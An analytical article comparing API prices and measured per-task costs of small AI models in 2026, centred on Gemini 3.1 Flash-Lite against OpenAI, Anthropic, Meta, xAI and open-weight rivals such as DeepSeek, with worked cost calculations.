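Anthropic's prices followed a similar pattern, with fewer changes. Anthropic charged $0.25/$1.25 for Haiku 3, the same input price as 3.1 Flash-Lite and a slightly lower output price. It intended to keep that rate for Haiku 3.5 but quadrupled it on 4 November 2024, explaining that the model had become more intelligent, according to Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*. It cut the price by 20% the following month, as Willison noted in *Claude 3.5 Haiku price drops by 20%*. Anthropic's *Claude 4.5 Haiku* lists the next model at $1/$5, the same price as Haiku 3.5 before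 the cut.

Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October 2026, costs 90% less than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and 50% less for longer ones. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Anthropic's figure that about 90% of earlier requests fell within the 100,000-token limit. Its headline puts the overall saving at around 75%. The overall saving may be less than 90% because the longer requests, though only a tenth of the total, can make up much more than a tenth of the bill.

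xAI seems to have gone the other way. In May 2026, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* still listed that model at $0.20/$0.50, the same price as Grok 4.1 Fast. Future AGI's *xAI models & pricing* marks several versions of Grok 4.1 Fast as deprecated, which usually means that a company plans to withdraw them. In June, the price tracker CloudPrice showed xAI charging $1.25/$2.50 for requests under the Grok 4 Fast name. The Rogue Marketing's *xAI Grok API Pricing May 2026* (2026) gives exactly that price for the newer Grok 4.3, so xAI was probably rerouting the old requests to the new model. These last three records are secondhand. If they are right, the only rival in Google's launch table that was cheaper than Flash-Lite became more than twice as expensive for most work within about three months.

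### Posted prices in December 2026

Meta entered this part of the market on 9 November with Muse Ember, its smallest model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists it at $0.10/$0.50, the same price as GPT-6 Luna and Haiku 5.5. The table lists these models beside Google's, along with the next sizes up.

| Model | Input | Output | A million example requests |
|---|---|---|---|
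| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.50 | $350 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | $950 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1,350 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $5.00 | $3,500 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $5,250 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $7,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite costs 2.5 times as much for input and three times as much for output as any of the three cheapest models. The newer 3.5 Flash-Lite costs three times as much for input and five times as much for output. Among Google's models, only older ones such as 2.5 Flash-Lite come close to the rivals' prices of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output.

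GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's model for everyday work and competes more with Google's middle tier than with Flash-Lite. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, notes that OpenAI has kept Sol at $2/$10 through three releases since September. Hydrogen costs 25% less than Sol but, according to Willison, 15 times as much as Luna or Haiku 5.5.

Meta compared Ember with Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna but not with any Gemini model. It may have picked the two models with the same price. Even so, eight months earlier, a company launching a cheap model would have had an obvious reason to include Flash-Lite.

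Google also sells one of these rival models. ModelIndex's *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists ten providers of Haiku 5.5, including Google's cloud platform at $0.10/$0.50. A business that already buys its AI through Google can therefore choose Anthropic's model at well under half the price of Flash-Lite.

The table's $350 for Haiku 5.5 is too low because it assumes no thinking. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, reports that developers can't turn off the model's reasoning and that it defaults to a medium level, while 3.1 Flash-Lite defaults to minimal. With an average of *t* thinking tokens per request, a million example requests on Haiku cost $350 + $0.50*t*. The cost reaches Flash-Lite's $950 at 1,200 thinking tokens per request, four times the length of the answer. Haiku should stay well below this on easy jobs but could exceed it on hard ones.

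### Long prompts

Flash-Lite compares better on long prompts because its rate is flat, while the three cheaper models all have higher rates above a certain prompt length. Willison's table lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.20/$0.75 above 272,000 tokens and Muse Ember at $0.30/$1.50 above 200,000. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Haiku 5.5 at $0.50/$2.50 above 100,000 tokens, with the higher rates applying to the whole request. The next table shows the cost in cents of reading a single prompt, assuming that OpenAI and Meta also apply their higher rates to the whole request.

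| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-6 Luna | Muse Ember | Haiku 5.5 | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 150,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| 250,000 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 500,000 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 12.5 | 15 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is half the price of Haiku 5.5 above 100,000 tokens and slightly cheaper than Ember above 200,000. It is never cheaper than Luna. So Google's price is competitive, but not the lowest, for a company that feeds whole books or code archives to a small model.

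In March, Flash-Lite also had the advantage of accepting longer prompts than some competitors. Google's launch table marked GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 as not supporting a million-token test. Luna, Ember and Haiku 5.5 now accept about a million tokens, and xAI listed two million for Grok 4 Fast. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026) lists a maximum answer length of 512,000 tokens for Ember, about eight times Flash-Lite's. But a model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. On Google's own retrieval test, 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 72.2% with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 21.3% with a million.

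### Audio, discounts and free use

Google has a clearer advantage in audio, which both Flash-Lite models accept directly. OpenAI prices its audio models separately, and the cheapest transcription on its September list costs $0.003 a minute, or 18 cents an hour. Transcribing an hour of speech with either Flash-Lite model costs less than half that, though OpenAI's transcription models are specialized and may be more accurate. ModelIndex lists image input for Haiku 5.5 but no audio. Ember is the most likely competitor in audio, because TrustList reports that Meta says it accepts audio and video as well as text and images.

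Batch discounts don't change the ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take 50% off for work that can wait, and OpenAI also has a half-price Flex service. Haiku 5.5 falls to $0.05/$0.25 in a batch. Even at its Batch rate, 3.1 Flash-Lite costs more than Haiku, Luna and Ember do at full price.

The rivals also charge less for repeated text. A million cached tokens cost 2.5 cents with 3.1 Flash-Lite, one cent with Luna or Haiku 5.5 and 0.4 cents with Ember. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes, or twice that price for an hour, but even an hour's storage with Haiku costs less than sending the text to Flash-Lite once.

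OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the tokens in the results. Google charges a higher rate but has a larger free allowance. If each prompt triggers one search, Google's search fees are lower than theirs below 17,500 searches a month and higher above that.

Willison reports that Hydrogen is now the model on Google's free tier. Anthropic and OpenAI instead give monthly API credits, and only to people on their more expensive subscriptions. The credits start at $100, enough for about 285,000 of the example requests on Haiku 5.5 with thinking turned off. OpenAI also offers a free content moderation model, so a developer who would use Flash-Lite only for moderation may not have to pay for a general model.

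### Tokenizers

The amount of text in a token differs between companies, and none of these comparisons adjust for that. Each model has a tokenizer, a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token in one vocabulary and two in another, so providers may bill different numbers of tokens for the same text.

Anthropic switched to a new tokenizer when it cut Haiku's price. Willison ran the same long prompt through a token counter for both models and found that Haiku 5.5 used about 1.25 times as many tokens as Haiku 4.5. At that ratio, text that cost $1.00 to process with Haiku 4.5 costs 12.5 cents with Haiku 5.5, so the real price cut is 87.5% rather than 90%. A prompt that came to just over 80,000 tokens with Haiku 4.5 will also pass Haiku 5.5's 100,000-token threshold for the higher rate, and cost five times as much per token as a prompt just below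 it.

The ratio varies with the material, since a vocabulary that suits English prose may break code or Hindi into many more pieces. It would have to be very large to change the main result, because Haiku 5.5 would need to produce 2.5 times as many tokens as 3.1 Flash-Lite from the same text before its input cost as much. A smaller ratio could cancel out smaller price gaps. After the July cut, GPT-5.6 Luna's input price was 20% below 3.1 Flash-Lite's, but its input would have cost the same if its tokenizer produced 25% more tokens. For the same reason, Luna, Ember and Haiku 5.5 have identical posted prices but probably don't cost exactly the same to run on a given text.

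Token prices are even harder to compare for sound and images. OpenAI charges $10 per million audio tokens for its small audio model and Google charges 50 cents for 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the two companies may turn a second of speech into different numbers of tokens, so prices per minute are a better guide. Providers can also add tokens the customer didn't write. When a developer gives Haiku 5.5 access to outside tools, Anthropic adds at least 286 tokens of instructions to each request and bills for them, which would make the input of the example request 14% longer.

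## Posted prices of open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it, so other companies can sell access to the model in competition with its developer. In March 2026, some of these models cost less than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mainly because their output was cheaper. By December, developers could buy access to a recent model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek for less than a fifth of Flash-Lite's price, but only from other companies. DeepSeek's newest model costs half as much as Flash-Lite at off-peak times and about the same at peak times.

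### How open weights affect the price

The developer of an open-weight model sets the price only for its own service. Another host has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, but not for training the model, so it can make a profit at a price too low to cover the developer's research costs. Large customers can also rent chips and run the model themselves, which limits what any host can charge them.

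DeepSeek's V4 Flash shows how little control a developer has over the price and availability of an open-weight model. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price to $0.22/$0.66, and to double that at peak times. Doubleword, a company that mainly runs batch jobs on open-weight models, lists the same model at $0.09/$0.18, or $0.05/$0.09 for customers who can wait 24 hours. DeepSeek retired V4 Flash from its own service in September, but other hosts still sell it. Flash-Lite customers won't be able to buy the model elsewhere once Google withdraws it.

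American companies publish weights too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and a year later Artificial Analysis counted 16 hosts for it. The lowest blended price (an average that assumes a certain mix of token types) was $0.04 per million tokens, and the highest was 8.9 times as much.

### March 2026

The table compares Flash-Lite with models from developers that publish weights. The gpt-oss price comes from Design for Online's *OpenAI: gpt-oss-120b*, which took it from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. The other prices are the developers' own, which VentureBeat collected at Flash-Lite's launch. The last column again shows the cost of a million example requests without thinking.

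| Model | Downloadable | Input | Output | A million example requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | $0.04 | $0.19 | $137 |
| Qwen 3 Turbo | No | $0.05 | $0.20 | $160 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | No | $0.10 | $0.40 | $320 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Yes | $0.15 | $1.20 | $660 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | $0.28 | $0.42 | $686 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No | $0.25 | $1.50 | $950 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | $0.60 | $3.00 | $2,100 |
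| GLM-5 | Yes | $1.00 | $3.20 | $2,960 |
| Qwen3-Max | No | $1.20 | $6.00 | $4,200 |

The Chinese company Alibaba publishes weights for many of its Qwen models, but the three in the table are services that Alibaba sells itself, so their prices should be grouped with those of closed models such as GPT-5 nano. Qwen3.5-Flash cost the same as Google's 2.5 Flash-Lite. Open weights don't guarantee a low price. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both larger models, cost two to three times as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite for the example requests.

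DeepSeek V3.2 cost slightly more than Flash-Lite for input, but Flash-Lite cost 3.6 times as much for output. DeepSeek therefore cost 10% more for the labeling job but 60% less for the translation job. Flash-Lite also compared worse on output than on input with gpt-oss and the two cheap Qwen services, while its gap with MiniMax M2.5 was wider on input. DeepSeek's output price had been much closer to Flash-Lite's until September 2025, when the company cut it by 75% from $1.68, The Decoder reported.

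The input price of MiniMax's M2.5 is uncertain. VentureBeat lists it as $0.15, but the documentation of LiteLLM, a program that connects software to many companies' models, lists it as $0.30. At the higher rate, the example requests would cost $960, ten dollars more than with Flash-Lite. VentureBeat's figure may be right, because the software company Apidog describes M2.5 as half the price of M2.5-Lightning, a faster version that VentureBeat lists at $0.30/$2.40.

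### DeepSeek's prices since March

DeepSeek cut its prices in the spring and raised them in August. In May, it made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent, which started a price war in China, according to *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). By the end of June, it had announced higher charges for busy hours.

| Period | DeepSeek's cheapest general model | Off-peak price | Peak price | A million example requests |
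|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | V3.2 | $0.28/$0.42 | same | $686 |
| Early August 2026 | V4 Flash | $0.14/$0.28 | same | $364 |
| From 17 August 2026 | V4 Flash | $0.22/$0.66 | $0.44/$1.32 | $638 or $1,276 |
| From 10 September 2026 | V4.1 Flash | $0.15/$0.60 | $0.30/$1.20 | $480 or $960 |

The early August price comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 (max)* and the next from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. The newspaper Beijing Business Today calculated in *闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”* (2026) that the August change raised the off-peak input price by 50% and the output price by 125% in yuan. An industry analyst told the paper that the official release would bring large deployments, and that a higher price was one way to keep the service running well under the load.

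V4.1 Flash reversed part of the increase. DeepSeek (2026) attributed the lower price to a more efficient design, which activates 8 billion of the model's 552 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. The rates in the table are from Franzen (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. The off-peak price for cached input, $0.003 per million tokens, is about an eighth of Flash-Lite's.

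Off-peak, V4.1 Flash costs 40% less than Flash-Lite for input and 60% less for output. At peak times it costs 20% more for input and 20% less for output, and the example requests cost almost the same on both models. DeepSeek charges peak rates on weekdays from 9 to 12 and from 14 to 18 Beijing time. In December, these hours fall in the evening and night in New York, so an American company with daytime traffic pays the lower rate, while a European one pays the peak rate for part of the morning.

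DeepSeek is no longer cheaper than the large American companies. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Ember cost $0.10/$0.50, which is less than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs off-peak, at least before counting thinking tokens. To pay less than that for a recent DeepSeek model, a developer has to use a host other than DeepSeek.

### One model at many prices

ModelIndex's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 offers of V4.1 Flash on 8 October. This table shows eight of them. The speeds are in output tokens per second, and ModelIndex had no speed for DeepSeek or Decart.

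| Host | Input | Output | Speed | A million example requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morph | $0.023 | $0.424 | 52 | $173 |
| Decart | $0.09 | $0.18 | – | $234 |
| Relace | $0.018 | $1.00 | 23 | $336 |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.42 | 145 | $406 |
| DeepSeek (off-peak) | $0.15 | $0.60 | – | $480 |
| CoreWeave | $0.20 | $0.65 | 189 | $595 |
| Modal | $0.30 | $1.20 | 170 | $960 |
| Fireworks | $0.30 | $1.20 | 48 | $960 |

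The page's headline offer is "$0.018 in / $0.18 out via Relace", but no host charges both prices. The headline combines Relace's input price with Decart's output price, and Relace charges $1.00 for output. A developer who chose Relace because of that headline would pay nearly twice as much for the example requests as with Morph.

Hosts that charge more aren't reliably faster. DeepInfra was three times as fast as Fireworks at less than half the price. Several hosts, including DeepSeek's Chinese competitors Alibaba and Baidu, charged exactly DeepSeek's peak rate, so they may have copied it.

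Hosts can also save money by storing the weights less precisely. Decart used four bits per number, and Morph and DeepInfra used eight. Lower precision takes less memory and computation but can make answers worse, as can setup errors. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis updated its results for hosts of gpt-oss after they fixed faults in their setups, as Willison noted. OpenAI also published a test that month for hosts to check their work. Artificial Analysis now scores each host's accuracy against a reference version. Flash-Lite's customers don't face these differences between hosts, because only Google runs the model.

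Marketplace prices also change from day to day. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) tracked OpenRouter's price for V4.1 Flash 1017, the October version of the model. The price fell from $0.15/$0.60 to $0.03/$0.20 on 24 November and returned to $0.15/$0.60 two days later. The example requests would have cost $480 at the higher price and $120 at the lower one.

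*DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that the price of the older V4 Flash changed from $0.13/$0.23 on 3 December to $0.045/$0.27 on 4 December, which lowered the cost of the example requests from $329 to $171. The headline attributes the cut to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek had already retired the model, so the change probably came from other hosts, or from OpenRouter's choice of which host's price to show. A company planning a year's budget can't count on $171, but even twice that is far less than the $950 the same requests have cost on Flash-Lite since March.

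### Renting the hardware

A company that rents chips pays by the hour, however many tokens it processes. Whether renting is cheaper than using Flash-Lite depends mostly on utilization, the share of the chips' capacity that the company uses.

The research firm SemiAnalysis measured MiniMax's model on Nvidia's H200 chip in *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar*, using requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. When each user received 56 tokens per second, a million tokens (input and output together) cost $0.14. This assumes $1.22 per chip-hour, the cost to a large cloud company that owns the hardware. Dividing $1.22 by $0.14 gives a throughput of about 8.7 million tokens per chip-hour.

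With eight input tokens for every output token, Flash-Lite's average price is

> (8 × $0.25 + 1 × $1.50) ÷ 9 = $0.389 per million tokens

A renter pays more than an owner. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the utilization at which the two options cost the same is

> $3.00 ÷ (8.7 × $0.389) = 89%

The next table shows the same calculation for the other speeds SemiAnalysis reports. Serving each user faster means serving fewer users at once, so throughput falls.

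| Tokens per second for each user | Million tokens per chip-hour | Break-even utilization at $3.00 | Break-even utilization at $1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 12.2 | 63% | 26% |
| 56 | 8.7 | 89% | 36% |
| 78 | 6.1 | none (126%) | 51% |

Few companies could keep rented chips 89% busy. Traffic that fills them only for eight hours each weekday uses 24% of the week. A company could improve on this by returning the chips when it doesn't need them, if the rental contract allows it, or by saving work that isn't urgent for quiet hours. But Google's Batch rate halves the price of Flash-Lite for work that can wait. At that rate, the break-even points double, and a company renting chips at $3 an hour can't match Google at any of the three speeds.

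The renter also needs a lot of traffic. At eight bits per parameter, the model's 230 billion parameters take up about 230 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141, so the smallest setup is two chips. Renting them would cost about $4,400 a month, enough to pay for 1.25 million requests of this size with Flash-Lite. The calculation leaves out engineers' time and spare capacity in case a chip fails, and including them would favor Google.

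Other hosts are even harder to beat on price. At $0.15/$1.20, MiniMax's own service costs $0.267 per million tokens for this mix, compared with $0.344 for a renter with fully occupied chips at the middle speed. A host that owns its chips and fills them with many customers' requests can match MiniMax's price and still cover SemiAnalysis's $0.14. For most companies, buying from a host is therefore the realistic way to use a cheap open-weight model. Renting chips makes more sense for a company that wants a smaller model, has modified one, or needs to keep its data on machines it controls.

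### What the lower price leaves out

Flash-Lite accepts audio and video, unlike most of these cheaper models. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* lists text and images as its only inputs, and gpt-oss-120b accepts only text. A developer who wants to summarize phone calls with either model needs a separate transcription model, which adds a second charge and another component that can fail. The price comparisons above are therefore of little use for audio tasks.

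Speed is less of an advantage for Google against open-weight models than it was against closed rivals in March. Artificial Analysis measured V4.1 Flash 1017 at 230 tokens per second, compared with the 363 Google reported for Flash-Lite. MiniMax M2.5 was far slower, at about 50, and its faster version cost twice as much. But Cerebras, a company that makes its own chips, runs gpt-oss-120b at 1,647 tokens per second, more than four times as fast as Flash-Lite.

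Reliability varies by host. In October, ModelIndex listed uptime of 100% for DeepInfra, 97.1% for Morph and 82.9% for Fireworks. A developer can switch hosts when one fails, or use a marketplace that switches automatically, but then has less control over the precision, speed and privacy terms of each request.

CheaperInference, another host on ModelIndex's list, charges $0.07/$0.30 for V4.1 Flash, or $0.14/$0.54 with a promise to retain no data. Where the data goes depends on the host as well as the model's country of origin. Google Cloud offers DeepSeek V3.2 with processing in the United States, so an American company can use a Chinese model under its existing contract with Google without sending anything to DeepSeek. However, Google's version accepts only text and documents, and it takes about 164,000 tokens at once, less than a sixth of Flash-Lite's limit.

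### American companies and Chinese models

Some large American companies already use Chinese open-weight models for the kind of work Google recommends for Flash-Lite. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, published a report on this practice on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. The report concludes that companies choose the models because they cost little, perform nearly as well as frontier models and can be freely customized (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

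According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb told investigators that it runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One model handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so the developers' revenue is a poor measure of how widely companies use their models.

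Price alone probably doesn't explain Airbnb's choice. If each of its 250,000 daily summaries were the size of the example request, Flash-Lite would cost about $240 a day, or $87,000 a year. Long calls would cost several times more, but Airbnb might still spend more on the engineers who customize and maintain a model. Customers can't download Flash-Lite and retrain it as they like, so a lower price from Google might have little effect on the choice of a company that wants to do so.

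The chairmen argue on security grounds that a model carries its developers' priorities and assumptions into every product built on it, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in its behavior. Companies can also adapt and rename a model until its origin is hard to trace. Running the model on American servers doesn't address either concern, although the committees accept that it greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The report also accuses major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities.

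The chairmen also warn about dependence on the models, which they compare to telecom equipment from the Chinese company Huawei that American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to tear out. They point to new licenses that require some large users to negotiate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Such restrictions would matter less for models that companies already have. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash under the MIT license, which allows free commercial use, and it can't recall the copies. A company would lose future versions and might find the old one hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

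The report also describes Chinese developers as having state support, running heavy losses, and selling at prices American developers struggle to match. That was a fair description of output prices in March. By the time the report came out, three American companies were selling closed models for less than DeepSeek charged. Those price cuts don't address the chairmen's separate complaint that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model.

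Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that their recommendations include an American open-weight program and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor and the third company in the investigation, did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. An earlier Chinese reply came on 2 August, two days after the chairmen announced a letter questioning DoorDash. In *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The chairmen don't really dispute the cost, since their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees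 Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), lists lower costs among the reasons to use the models.

### Gemma

Google has published its own open-weight models, called Gemma, since 2024. They are mostly much smaller than the DeepSeek and MiniMax models, and suit simple work on modest hardware. StormRouter's *DeepSeek* includes Gemma 3 12B, which has 12 billion parameters, in a list of models similar to DeepSeek V3.2. It gives the price as $0.17 per million tokens, which seems to be the input and output prices added together. The same sum for Flash-Lite is $1.75, about ten times as much.

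Developers who want to customize a model, or who are wary of Chinese ones, can use Google's Gemma for less than the price of Flash-Lite. But Google earns money from Gemma only if they run it on Google's cloud, and competing hosts limit what Google could charge for that. A 12-billion-parameter model is unlikely to match Flash-Lite on harder requests, but Gemma may take over some of the simplest labeling and routing work, for which 3.1 Flash-Lite became expensive when Google raised the price.

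## Measured cost per task

A low price per token saves money only if the model doesn't need many more tokens to do the work. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measures the combined effect by running every model on the same tests and adding up the cost. In May 2026, the total was $93.60 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, about a third of the total for Gemini 3 Flash. But 3.1 Flash-Lite reportedly cost about 20% more to run than the older 2.5 Flash-Lite, despite using less than half as many tokens. The increase is larger for simple bulk work such as labeling, because the output is already so short that there are few tokens to save.

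### How Artificial Analysis adds up the bill

The tests make up the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark that Artificial Analysis revises every few months. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company takes the token counts each provider reports, estimates from live measurements how much of the input would come from a cache, and multiplies the tokens by the posted prices.

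At first, Artificial Analysis published only the total cost. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a cost per task, which was the total divided by the number of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* now defines cost per task as a weighted average in which each test has the same weight as in the score.

Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, listed the May totals for four Google models. The table compares them with 3.1 Flash-Lite.

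| Model | Cost to run the index | Price per token, relative to 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cost to run, relative to 3.1 Flash-Lite | Implied token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | $93.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 Flash | $278.26 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3.1 Pro | $892.28 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| 3.5 Flash | $1,551.60 | 6 | 16.6 | 2.8 |

The last column is the cost ratio divided by the price ratio. A single price ratio covers both input and output because Google charges six times as much for output as for input on all four models. The figure is only approximate for Pro, which has a higher rate for long prompts. Flash-Lite used the fewest tokens of the four, so it saved more money than its lower price alone would have. Pro costs eight times as much per token as Flash-Lite, but it cost 9.5 times as much to run.

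Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google's middle tier, has a lower posted price than 3.1 Pro, its top tier, but its bill was 74% higher. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model generated about as many output tokens as 3 Flash (73 million against 72 million) but processed many more input tokens, mainly because it took more turns in the agentic tests. At posted prices, output accounts for about $657 of the 3.5 Flash bill and $216 of the 3 Flash bill, leaving about $895 and $62 for input. If none of the input came from a cache, 3.5 Flash processed almost five times as many input tokens as 3 Flash.

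Extra turns are expensive because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at each one. If every turn adds *m* tokens, an agent that takes *k* turns reads a total of

> *m* × *k*(*k* + 1) ÷ 2 tokens

The input totals 55*m* over 10 turns and 210*m* over 20, so doubling the turns almost quadruples it. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by George Cameron of Artificial Analysis, reports that agents take 20 to 100 turns per task. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but doesn't change how fast the input grows.

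The thinking setting can affect cost as much as the choice of model. On Willison's list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $3,357 at its highest effort setting and $1,199 at medium, though the price per token is the same.

Token use also explains why Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 57% more to run than 3.7 Flash. Digital Matters reports a bill of $687.92 for 3.7 Flash, which scored 45, and $1,077.95 for 3.8 Flash, which scored 47. It attributes the difference to output, which rose from 79 million tokens to 140 million. But at the posted price, the extra 61 million output tokens account for only $229 of the $390 increase. The rest probably came from input, as it did with 3.5 Flash.

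### The break-even with 2.5 Flash-Lite

On the day of the March launch, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News cited Artificial Analysis as reporting that 3.1 Flash-Lite used fewer than half as many tokens as 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning turned on for both, but cost 20% more to run on the full index. The commenter expected the lower token use to make the new model cheaper for many tasks.

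It would have to be much lower. Suppose both models read *i* input tokens, the old model writes *o* output tokens and the new one writes *p*. The new model is cheaper only if

> 0.25*i* + 1.50*p* < 0.10*i* + 0.40*o*

which rearranges to

> *p* ÷ *o* < 0.267 − 0.10 × (*i* ÷ *o*)

3.1 Flash-Lite costs less than 2.5 Flash-Lite on output alone only if it writes less than 27% as many output tokens, based on the ratio of their output prices (0.40 ÷ 1.50). Including input costs lowers that threshold further.

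| Input tokens per output token with 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite costs less if its output is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% of the old output |
| 0.5 | 21.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 6.7% |
| 2.67 or more | impossible |

A translation has about one input token per output token, so 3.1 Flash-Lite would have to use a sixth as many output tokens as 2.5 Flash-Lite to match its cost. For a classification task with 2,000 input tokens and ten output tokens, no saving on output could offset the higher input price. In practice, the new model can be cheaper only where the old one would have generated a lot of thinking tokens. Thinking is off by default in 2.5 Flash-Lite, so many of its users had no thinking tokens to save.

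If the commenter's output had fallen by exactly half and input had stayed the same, the bill would have risen by at least 88%. An increase of only 20% means that output fell to 32% of the old level or less, or that input also fell. So token use probably fell well below half, and the savings still didn't offset the higher prices.

### A moderation job

A website that checks 10 million comments a month would use 5 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens if each request has 500 input tokens, including the site's rules, and the model returns a 20-token verdict. The table shows the monthly bill at Standard prices, first without thinking and then with an equal number of thinking tokens for every comment.

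| Model | No thinking | 100 thinking tokens | 300 thinking tokens | 1,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $580 | $980 | $1,780 | $4,580 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $600 | $1,100 | $2,100 | $5,600 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $1,550 | $3,050 | $6,050 | $16,550 |
| GPT-5 mini | $1,650 | $3,650 | $7,650 | $21,650 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2,000 | $4,500 | $9,500 | $27,000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6,000 | $11,000 | $21,000 | $56,000 |

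The models' order by cost changes only when some use more thinking tokens than others. Each thinking token per comment adds $15 a month to the bill for 3.1 Flash-Lite, so seven are enough to make it more expensive than GPT-5 mini without thinking. At 30 it costs as much as 3.5 Flash-Lite without thinking, and at about 300, or roughly 200 words of reasoning, it costs more than Haiku 4.5. Similarly, 2.5 Flash-Lite with about 243 thinking tokens per comment costs as much as 3.1 Flash-Lite with none.

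Reasoning models can easily write that much. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in benchmark runs. At that share, a 20-token verdict would require about 357 thinking tokens, and the monthly bill with 3.1 Flash-Lite would be about $6,900. The real figure should be much lower, because most comments are easier to judge than a benchmark question and Flash-Lite defaults to minimal thinking. The paper also describes heavy reasoning as inefficient for routing, formatting and short answers.

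More thinking doesn't always improve the answers. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, five times under each of two settings. One setting asked for high effort and the other left the effort unspecified, which also means high according to Anthropic's documentation. The explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the unspecified one 7.0 cents. The model got 92.7% and 91.3% of the answers right, respectively, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In a much smaller test with GPT-5.4 mini, high effort cost four times as much as low effort, and the model got four out of five problems right both times.

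The cost of individual calls also varied widely. With effort explicitly set to high, the median call to Sonnet cost 4.2 cents and the most expensive cost 59 cents. A company that budgets from a handful of test requests may miss the expensive ones.

### From a score of 34 to a score of 6

In November, Artificial Analysis gave 3.1 Flash-Lite a score of 6 on the Intelligence Index, against a median of 21 for comparable models, and put its cost at $0.19 per task. The model generated 32.4 million output tokens over the whole index, a third of the median of 97.1 million, and took 0.8 minutes per task, against a median of 6.7. Artificial Analysis marks the model as deprecated and suggests 3.5 Flash-Lite instead.

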